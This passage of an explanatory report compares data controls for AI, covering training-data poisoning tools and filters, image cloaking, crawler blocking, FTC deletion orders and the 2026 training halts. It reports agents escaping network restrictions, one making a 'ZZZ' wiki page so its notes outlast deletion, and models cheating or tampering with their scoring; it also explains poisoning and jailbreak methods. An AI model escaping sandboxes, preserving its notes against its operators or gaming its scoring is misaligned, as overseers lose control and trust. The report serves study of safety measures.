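Zhang and colleagues then followed the output of three tools, Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine, towards the training data. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which serve crawlers an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth. Nepenthes chains together words that often follow one another in real writing, so a few words at a time look normal but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine produces titles, strings of words and links.

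To measure the waste, the team sent a crawler into a local copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with pages of the same size. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it was still finding more than four new addresses per request when the team stopped it after 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses left to visit. A tarpit can therefore hold a crawler indefinitely unless the crawler's owner limits the number of pages it takes per site.

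A poisoned page can affect training only if a crawler saves it. Commercial developers don't publish what their crawlers save, so the team searched Common Crawl, from which many developers build their corpora. They checked eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such output. Three had output in the archive's monthly crawls from January to June 2026:

| Source | Saved copies | Distinct documents |
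|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The total leaves out 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in the data had disclosed them. The tools' developers ran all three sources in the table. Poison Fountain relies on independent sites to pass on its output. The team also checked one such site and found no record of it in the archive. The owner of another address had blocked AI crawlers, the programs the trap was meant for.

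Developers filter what they collect, and Reddit users disagree about whether this removes the poison. In 43 threads with claims the team could test, 11 claimed that the output gets through and 16 expected filters to catch it. The team rebuilt the filters behind three public text corpora (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and behind the code used to train a model called StarCoder2. The table gives the percentage of each kind of material that survived:

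| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 | |
| Nepenthes text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 | |
| Iocaine text | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 | |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 | |
| Poison Fountain code | | | | 93.6 |
| Real code from GitHub | | | | 95.0 |

(The Nepenthes figures are for a version built from web text.)

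The code filter hardly distinguished poisoned code from real code, because it checks whether code is well formed, and nearly all of the poisoned code was. Three members of the team checked a sample by hand and found at least one error, such as a misused function or faulty logic, in 66.5% of the poisoned code before filtering and 65.2% of what survived. They found nothing wrong with the remaining third, so Poison Fountain also supplies a fair amount of usable code. The 93.6% needs a qualification, because StarCoder2 was trained on files in public code repositories. Poison Fountain's code would reach a model like it only if someone uploaded the code to a repository.

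How much poisoned text survived depended on the filter, and none of the filters removed it for being false. Most removals came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed real technical documentation even more often. Poison Fountain's text survived two filters more often than unfiltered web pages did, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. When the team rebuilt the blogger's tarpit, one change in punctuation raised its text's survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

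A developer could ask a language model to look for the errors, but the six models the team tried were unreliable. Their agreement with the human checkers scored between 0.16 and 0.57, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers scored 0.92 among themselves. Running the code would catch some errors. Blocking known sources is simpler still, and a blocklist of three sources would have removed all 564 documents.

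The team also looked for tool output in FineWeb itself, a released corpus built from crawls up to June 2025. Of the three sources, only the Nepenthes maze was in Common Crawl by then. Two crawls had captured 36 of its pages. The team searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those crawls and found one maze page. The rebuilt filters let through 3.0% of the archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to remain.

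Zhang and colleagues measured how far this output spreads but did not train a model on it, so their study does not show how it would affect one. People who favour poisoning often cite the experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a single response to a single trigger. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), for example, claims that this number could compromise the outputs of models of any size. Poison Fountain's errors, however, differ from one document to the next and share no trigger, so they are closer to plausible false text. A model might learn an error about a little-used software library, but an error about the basic commands of a popular language would be far outnumbered by correct examples.

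### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker could spread poisoned text beyond a few websites of their own by posting it in comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such comments would reach a training corpus. They used archived pages rather than live sites, replacing real comments with short planted ones and then applying the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3.

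The estimate multiplies three shares. The team detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far also passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Out of a million pages chosen at random, about 34,000 have comments, 24,400 keep the planted text after extraction, and 1,340 end up in the corpus. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The calculation assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number of pages needed.

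Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which would also make many planted messages ineffective. In the team's test, rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to trigger gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived in substance. The team also found that online advertisements don't work for planting poison, because their main content never appears in the text that crawlers save.

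Unlike the CISPA team, Graf and colleagues trained models on their poisoned text, using models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. It shifted preferences in models of every size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones under 15%.

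The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the smallest dose of poisoned data, 0.001%, was 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation. If about one attempt in 750 succeeds, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to bias a fairly small model towards one aircraft maker, and fine-tuning would then remove most of the bias.

A false page can influence a chatbot much faster through web search than through training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing an invented article about tech journalists' skill at eating hot dogs, with himself ranked first. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. They had probably found the page through a search and read it into their context windows. Despite the paper's title, the cause was almost certainly not poisoned training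 data, since developers don't train and release a new model in a day. Taking down the page, or ranking it lower in search results, would remove the error without changing the weights.

### Cloaked images

Artists use data as leverage far more often than programmers do. A third of the actions that Zhang and colleagues found in communities devoted to arguing about AI involved image cloaking, altering a picture so that it misleads a model but looks almost the same to a person. People have downloaded the two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge.

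Glaze is meant to stop a model from copying an artist's style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. Glaze picks a style moderately different from the artist's own, choosing among artists whose work is in the public domain. It then adjusts the picture so that a model detects features of that other style, while keeping the visible change below a limit the artist sets. A model trained on the picture should then imitate the artist's style poorly.

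Nightshade is closer to sabotage, because it teaches the model a wrong association between words and images. Fewer than 100 altered pictures can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite. As with poisoned text, the damage is narrow, and a generator that draws one subject badly still draws the others.

Trainers have found ways around both tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar programs on the work of ten artists. For each artist, the team treated 18 protected pictures with one of four cleaning methods, built mostly from standard image-processing software, and then trained Stable Diffusion to imitate them. They asked people to compare the results with imitations of unprotected work. Every protection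 failed against at least some of the cleaning methods, and the best imitations were as good as those made from unprotected pictures. Even without cleaning, a different training script alone made Glaze perform worse than its makers had reported.

Glaze's developers responded with a new version that blocks these particular methods. Hönig and colleagues doubt that any version can give lasting protection, because the artist has to act first. Once someone has saved a protected picture, the artist can't update that copy, and the person who saved it can wait for a better tool to remove the protection.

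One such tool appeared the following year in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download the protection software, so the team used it to produce protected pictures, trained a program to recognise the traces it leaves, and had the program remove them. The program identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without mislabelling any clean ones, and the team also tested it against Glaze.

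If a good detector lets the developer find and discard the altered pictures, a saboteur gains nothing, but an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training data succeeds. The artist may lose that protection if the developer cleans the pictures and trains on them instead. A large company can easily do without one portfolio, but someone who wants to imitate a particular artist needs that artist's work and has a strong reason to clean it.

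*Nightshade* (2023) suggests that tools of this kind might push developers to negotiate licences. The tools can do this without ruining a model, as long as they make unlicensed pictures more trouble to use than licensed ones. Programs like LightShed reduce that trouble.

### Harm to bystanders

Poison that worked would also harm the models' users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the worst damage might occur in systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks than the big chatbots. One of its examples is a medical assistant that gives excellent advice on everything except one condition. If so, poison aimed at the richest developers would do the most harm to organisations outside the dispute.

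In the Stuff article, the Monash University researchers take the objection seriously but still defend some poisoning as civil disobedience. They compare it to workers' sabotage in labour disputes and argue that it could be justified where AI companies harm people's rights with the state's approval. They also concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning might add to the harms it is meant to resist. Its legality is also uncertain. They think individuals might face criminal penalties under US or UK computer-misuse laws, while the European Union's AI Act requires developers to prevent and detect poisoning.

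They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience a stabilising device in a constitutional system. But Rawls meant a public act by people who accept the legal consequences. Data poisoning works best when the developer doesn't notice it, in which case users don't notice it either. An openly announced boycott would fit his description better.

### Shutting out the crawlers

Website owners can also refuse to supply data. The traditional way is robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore it, so some owners also limit how many pages a visitor can request, or use a service that blocks crawlers, such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites.

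The number of websites that refuse AI crawlers has grown quickly since 2023. Zhang and colleagues cite a count in which more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. The first figure covers a fixed list of major sources, while the second includes sites of any size. Neither measures the share of the web's text that is now closed to AI crawlers.

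Some owners go further and give crawlers useless content in place of the page. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface released for this purpose. A tool like this can keep the real text out of the training corpus even if a developer's filter discards the gibberish before it can harm the model.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much refusal worsens a developer's model. If a random 28% of Chinchilla's training tokens had been unavailable, the model's loss would have risen by about 0.8%, based on the constants Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. Other developers have so much text that they might not need to train on less. The Olmo team had a pool of about 9 trillion tokens for a training mix of about 6 trillion, so removing 28% of the pool would still leave about 6.5 trillion.

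These calculations probably underestimate how much blocking harms models. Owners don't block crawlers at random, and a well-kept news archive or reference site is more useful to a developer than the same number of tokens from average pages. If every large medical publisher blocked crawlers, a model might become noticeably worse at medicine while its overall loss barely changed.

Publishers withhold content for commercial reasons or on principle, so what they withhold has little to do with how dangerous it is. A newspaper's refusal keeps a model from learning last week's election result, but a virology paper on an open server remains available.

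### What developers can use instead

The simplest substitute for crawling a blocked site is an archived copy made before the block. C4, for example, still contains text from sources that have since closed to crawlers. Blocking therefore affects new material most.

Developers can also use the same text more than once, as the Olmo team did. Repetition helps a model learn more from the text, but it can't add facts the text never contained.

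A third option is for developers to buy access, which suits publishers whose objection is that they aren't paid. This favours rich developers, and gives the publisher some control for as long as the developer needs new material. That control doesn't extend to models already trained on the licensed text, unless the contract requires the developer to delete them.

Developers can also use models to write training text. Models can rephrase and extend a developer's existing data, which research on model collapse found to be fairly safe as long as the original human text stays in the mix. In mathematics and programming, models can go beyond that data because software can check their attempts and reward the successful ones. Somebody still has to observe and report recent events, because software has no such way to check a model's account of them.

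How much human text is left depends heavily on how selective developers are. Mohri and colleagues put the full Common Crawl archive at about 240 trillion tokens, some 40 times Olmo 3's training mix. But a standard filter kept only 2.1% of their sample. At that rate, the whole archive would yield about 5 trillion tokens, less than the Olmo team used. By that standard, developers are already close to the limit of good public web text, and it would hurt them if the best sites refused access. But the limit is much further away if larger models can learn from the rest of the archive, as Mohri and colleagues' experiments suggest they can with enough computing power.

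### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can go beyond withholding data and require a company to destroy what it has built. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required this of companies it accused of misusing personal data. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older practice of making wrongdoers give up their profits.

A company that deleted only the data would keep most of the benefit. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model's functions come from the data it learned from, so removing every trace of the data means removing the model too.

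The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had collected information about Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from the illegally collected data.

The case against Everalbum, a photo app company, was closer to modern AI. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users face recognition would stay off unless they turned it on, but that for some users it was on by default and couldn't be turned off. The FTC also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a January 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the photos and, within ninety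 days, any models or algorithms developed with them.

FTC commissioners had previously let offenders keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data", according to a statement quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, three lawyers who wrote about the case. The statement calls the new policy a course correction.

The third case involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which marketed a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight and allegedly collected their health information without their parents' permission. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* quotes Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, as saying that the order required the companies to delete the data, "destroy any algorithms derived from it" and pay a penalty.

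The same reasoning could apply to a language model, as CyberScoop notes, but the stakes would be much higher. Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require destroying a model trained on trillions of tokens because of one improper dataset. Mintz quotes another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who traced the remedy to the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation". A company could argue that destroying a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars over a small part of its data isn't reasonably tailored.

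A company ordered to delete a model might offer to unlearn the data instead. Deeb and Roger's relearning experiments are a good reason to refuse that offer, because a little retraining recovered most of the supposedly removed knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the data would satisfy the order, but it would cost the company about as much as losing the model.

### Checking deletion, and copies out of reach

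Regulators can easily set a deadline for deletion, but they have difficulty verifying that it happened. An inspector can confirm that a product has left the market and that certain files are gone from certain machines, but cannot prove that nobody kept a backup of the weights. In practice, regulators have to rely on the company's records and its fear of being caught lying.

Models derived from the one ordered deleted make this harder. A company may have fine-tuned that model into several others, or trained a new one on its answers. The Everalbum wording, which covers models developed "in whole or in part using" the data, clearly includes the fine-tuned versions. Whether it includes a model trained only on the first one's output is debatable, though such a model can acquire much of the first one's knowledge.

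LexBlog argues that after a deletion order, large companies can absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data and rebuild within days or weeks. It also notes that the Everalbum order included no fine. That timescale fits the small models of that period. Large language models cost far more to train, so an order would now be a heavier penalty, but it would still only delay a company that had lawful data to train on.

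The remedy spread in its first years. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law paper, reports that other enforcers and private litigants around the world have begun to invoke it, including in cases beyond unlawful data collection. It may now be losing favour in the United States. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

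None of these orders would work against a model whose weights are public. If the FTC ordered the developers of Olmo 3 to destroy it, they could obey in full, and everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. The order would not bind those people, many of whom would live outside the United States, and the FTC would have no list of them.

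## How data and memory controls compare with other safety measures

A deletion order works only on the copies of a model that a regulator can find, and every other way of controlling an AI system also has limits. Governments can restrict the chips that train and run models. Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, choose who may use it, or switch it off. Compared with these measures, data controls are good at keeping one subject out of a model, especially a model whose weights will be public. They are a poor way to stop a system or its training. When OpenAI and Anthropic halted training work in 2026, both paused the runs rather than damaging the data.

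### Five tests

Five questions bring out the differences between measures:

- Who can use it? Only a developer can filter a corpus, whereas anyone with a website can publish poisoned text.
- How fast does it act? An operator can shut down an agent in seconds, but a filter affects only the next model.
- How selective is it? Token filtering removed medicine and spared most of biology. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything in it.
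- Can someone undo or evade it? Reloading a clean copy undoes a bit flip, and a cleverly worded request may get past a refusal.
- Does it survive copying? Anything built into the weights goes wherever they go, while a program on the developer's servers stays behind.

A measure can do badly on some of these criteria and still suit the job. Speed, for example, matters far more when an agent is deleting someone's email than when a developer is deciding what next year's model should learn.

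### Why chips are easier to control than data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so the chips are detectable. They are excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell them and two companies can't use the same chip at once. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and calculate how many operations they perform. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

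Data is harder to control than computing chips. Someone could copy the 22 TB of text behind the larger Olmo 3 model in about two days over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the original holder would still have it all, whereas anyone who wants a second set of the 1,024 chips in the Olmo team's cost estimate has to buy or rent them. Nobody can tell from outside a building what is on the disks inside. The number of tokens in a dataset is a poor measure of its value, and thousands of organisations can collect web pages.

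The scaling law implies that a shortage of chips and a shortage of text harm a model's performance by similar amounts. Suppose Chinchilla's developers had lost half of their computing power and had shrunk the model and its training data by the same proportion to fit. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, the model's loss would have risen by about 1.4%, compared with 1.8% if they had lost half of the data and kept the model the same size. Restricting chips is the better control because a developer who loses them can't easily get more.

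### Cheap training and scarce data

Chip controls work best on the largest training runs, and not every dangerous model needs one. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. At six operations per weight per token, the main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model took:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations

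That is about a tenth of the threshold. The models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22, more than 400 times below it.

The computing needed for a given result also falls as methods improve. For example, Guo, Peng and colleagues' artificial sequences cut the natural text that one model needed by up to 49%. Savings from different methods don't always combine. But if a developer halved the computing needed four times, it could train the same model with a sixteenth of the original amount, and a limit on the number of operations would no longer cover that model.

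Defenders of chip controls can reply that the richest developers use the same savings to build better models, so the most capable model at any given time still needs an enormous cluster. That seems right, and it means chip controls can delay the spread of an ability more reliably than they can prevent it. They do even less to prevent small changes to existing models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining a filtered model costs $50, which would rent one chip for about a day at $2 an hour, and no government would notice use that small.

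Another reply is that some data is scarce. A laboratory has to run experiments to find out what an altered virus does in an animal, and few laboratories can do this safely. Unpublished results of this kind share two of the properties that make chips controllable, which are that there are few suppliers and that the owner can refuse access. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed Biosecurity Data Levels rely on these properties, and the experiments with protein models partly support the proposal. The largest of those models had 3 billion weights, far too few for a rule aimed at the biggest language models to cover it. For specialised biology, then, controlling new data may well be more useful than controlling chips.

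Data controls are also more brittle than chip controls because a single leak can make a dataset available to everyone, while a smuggled crate of chips provides only the computing power of those chips.

### Refusals, classifiers and access limits

Most developers deal with dangerous requests after pretraining. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on examples of declining such requests, or reward it for declining. The knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, and the model learns when not to use it. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an answer anyway.

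OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, and the newer Astra refused 91.5%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. With the older model's 41% failure rate, that figure would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose the test requests, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly a small failure rate adds up when nobody limits the number of attempts.

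Developers add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Some of these also read the model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with later checks on users' activity, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An attacker may still spread a request over several conversations so that no single one looks bad, though OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle this. Classifiers also stop legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that they may interrupt long-running agents and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

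Access limits decide who can use a model. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders. Governments can also influence these limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI was staggering the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and that the US government had to clear customers first. Developers can put an access limit in place much faster than a new model, and the limit works even if the model has complete knowledge of the subject. It fails when approved users share passwords or have bad intentions.

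None of these measures deals well with a model that behaves properly only during testing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that neither safety training based on human feedback nor red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) is robust to such failures. For example, after Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests, the company acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

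Data filtering could help against some jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model can't recite what it never learned. But a company can update a classifier soon after it learns of a new jailbreak, while a gap in a pretraining filter remains until the company trains another model. Refusals, classifiers and access limits are therefore the more practical first choice for a model that only its developer can run, and filtering is a useful backup.

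### When anyone can download the weights

The order changes when a developer publishes the weights. A classifier is a separate program, so a person who downloads the model can leave it out. Access limits no longer apply, since the user doesn't have to go through a company to use the model. The 64 GB of weights in the larger Olmo 3 model fit in the memory of a single high-end AI chip.

A model's refusals remain when its weights are copied, but flipping a few bits in the weights can remove most of them, and a little fine-tuning can undo other safeguards added after training. Current unlearning methods hold up better than older ones, but none has been shown to withstand as much retraining as models trained on filtered data have.

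With a filtered model, someone has to supply the missing text. This protection is modest, but the other measures give almost none.

### The halts of 2026

The pauses of 2026 are the best available evidence of how a developer stops a powerful AI system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one in which the company paused access to a model it had trained for long tasks, because limited use by its own staff had revealed new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed.

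A larger halt followed the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

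Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks and the software that scores them) for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for human review.

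The September halt at OpenAI began with a training run in which the agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also stopped training that model for good, even though the scoring had already penalised the behaviour.

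OpenAI resumed training the other models on 1 October, which it counts as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, and OpenAI says it fixed these before restarting. There is little outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs to those.

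In all of these cases, people decided to pause systems they controlled. The corpora, weights and checkpoints survived, so most of the work could resume within weeks. That probably made the decision easier, because a company is much more willing to accept a pause it can reverse than to destroy a model.

But a halt of this kind depends on the judgement of the people in charge. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The September run continued for much longer than that. There were also signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Companies can also disagree about whether to pause at all. In August, Anthropic said a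 pause on its most capable models wasn't necessary if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In February, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to trick the software that scored its work. Data controls were part of the repair, in which the company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments. This cleanly erased the learned behavior because the company had caught the problem early and had a copy of the model from before it began.

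OpenAI's change was a form of withholding. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as an offline environment. A model can still learn from stored pages, so it mainly loses the ability to act on other people's computers.

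### How developers and official reports rate data controls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* favours several layers of protection, since any one can fail, and doesn't rank safety measures. It includes data filtering as one layer, although filtering is costly and makes errors at full scale.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safety requirements on how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The company's more specific lists give data a small role. The cybersecurity plan described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* combines access and network controls, training to steer models away from harmful requests, detection tools, and outside testing. The August 2026 plan lists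 monitoring, alignment and security. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI says that changes to the composition of the pretraining data were among the improvements that made the model better aligned.

A cybersecurity plan can reasonably leave out data filtering, because understanding how software breaks requires knowing how it works. Removing the dangerous knowledge would make a model worse at programming. OpenAI also wants defenders to use a model's cybersecurity abilities. Knowledge of biological weapons is easier to separate from what a model should know, and OpenAI did filter biology data for the open-weight model it released in 2025.

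Filtering takes little computing, so the amount of computing required doesn't explain the preference. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computing used for training. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because they refer to different kinds of computing.

Anthropic puts more weight on data, though mostly on the tasks, or environments, used in reinforcement learning. It says that environments that reward cheating, or that nobody can solve honestly, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks. As an experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations,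 this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither versions from before this training nor the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

Training on damaged data produced a more dangerous model. This is strong evidence that the quality of training data matters for safety, and equally strong evidence against damaging data to make a system safe.

Proposals for new laws also tend to focus on monitoring. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

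### Four cases

The table applies the five tests to four situations, each with a data or memory control and an alternative. For the outsiders, both measures act through data because most outsiders have access to nothing else.

| Case | Measure | Who can use it | Speed | Selectivity | How it fails | If others have copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer removes weapons knowledge | Filter the corpus | The developer | Only at the next training run | Good, with some loss in nearby subjects | Someone retrains the model or supplies a document | Still works until someone retrains the copy |
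| A developer removes weapons knowledge | Refusals and classifiers | The developer | Fast, with no new pretraining | Good, with false alarms | Jailbreaks | Users can remove refusals and leave out classifiers |
| A government stops a training run | Corrupt data or weights | A state with secret access | Uncertain | Uncertain | The developer returns to a clean checkpoint | Copies elsewhere are unharmed |
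| A government stops a training run | Shut down the chips | A government with power over the data centre | Immediate once it acts | Poor if other work shares the building | The run moves to chips elsewhere | A copied checkpoint can resume elsewhere |
| An operator stops an agent | Clear its memory | The operator | Seconds | Poor, since safety instructions may go too | The agent finds its place again | Other copies carry on |
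| An operator stops an agent | End the process and withdraw its permissions | The operator | Seconds, once someone decides | Good | Software restarts it, or a copy goes unnoticed | Works only on copies the operator controls |
| Outsiders slow the industry | Publish poisoned data | Almost anyone | Months | Poor, with harm to ordinary users | Filters, blocklists and older archives | Finished models are unaffected |
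| Outsiders slow the industry | Withhold their own data | Whoever owns it | Months | Good for the owner's material | Archives, purchases and substitutes | Finished models are unaffected |

The case for data controls is strongest when a developer wants to remove weapons knowledge. If the developer will keep the weights private, it can start with refusals and classifiers, then add a training-data filter for subjects where a single jailbreak could be disastrous. If it plans to publish the weights, it should start with the filter, which has to be in place before training begins.

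Chips are the obvious target for a government that wants to stop a training run, but it would also need to secure the saved checkpoints. If a government had stopped the larger Olmo 3 model on day 40 of its 47 days of pretraining and intermediate training, the latest checkpoint would have been a 64 GB file, and anyone with that file and a similar cluster could have completed the remaining week or so of training. Control over stored weights is therefore a useful supplement to control over chips. Covert sabotage of the data would be slower and less certain.

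In 2026, the US government's unwillingness to slow AI development was a bigger obstacle than the choice of safety measure. President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it told the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

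An operator should end an agent's process and withdraw its permissions before changing its memory, because a running agent can make new copies of its notes while the operator deletes them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that stored messages on a public wiki. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The administrator could delete pages but couldn't stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them by ending their access to the wiki, whatever they had written there. The operator will also want the notes afterwards as evidence.

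Outsiders have the weakest position because poisoning campaigns and blocked crawlers can affect only future models, and only the stages of training that use public text. Much of the work that companies paused in 2026 was reinforcement learning on environments that developers supply themselves, so a newspaper that keeps its articles out of the next corpus would not slow that work. Anthropic says that by spring it was producing these environments faster than it could check them.

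Outsiders who found and published evidence of misbehaviour may have had more influence. Researchers traced the wiki posts, and Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Condon describes growing pressure from lawmakers and technical experts on AI companies to slow down. The effect of that pressure is hard to judge because OpenAI attributed its September pause to the gap in its own network controls.
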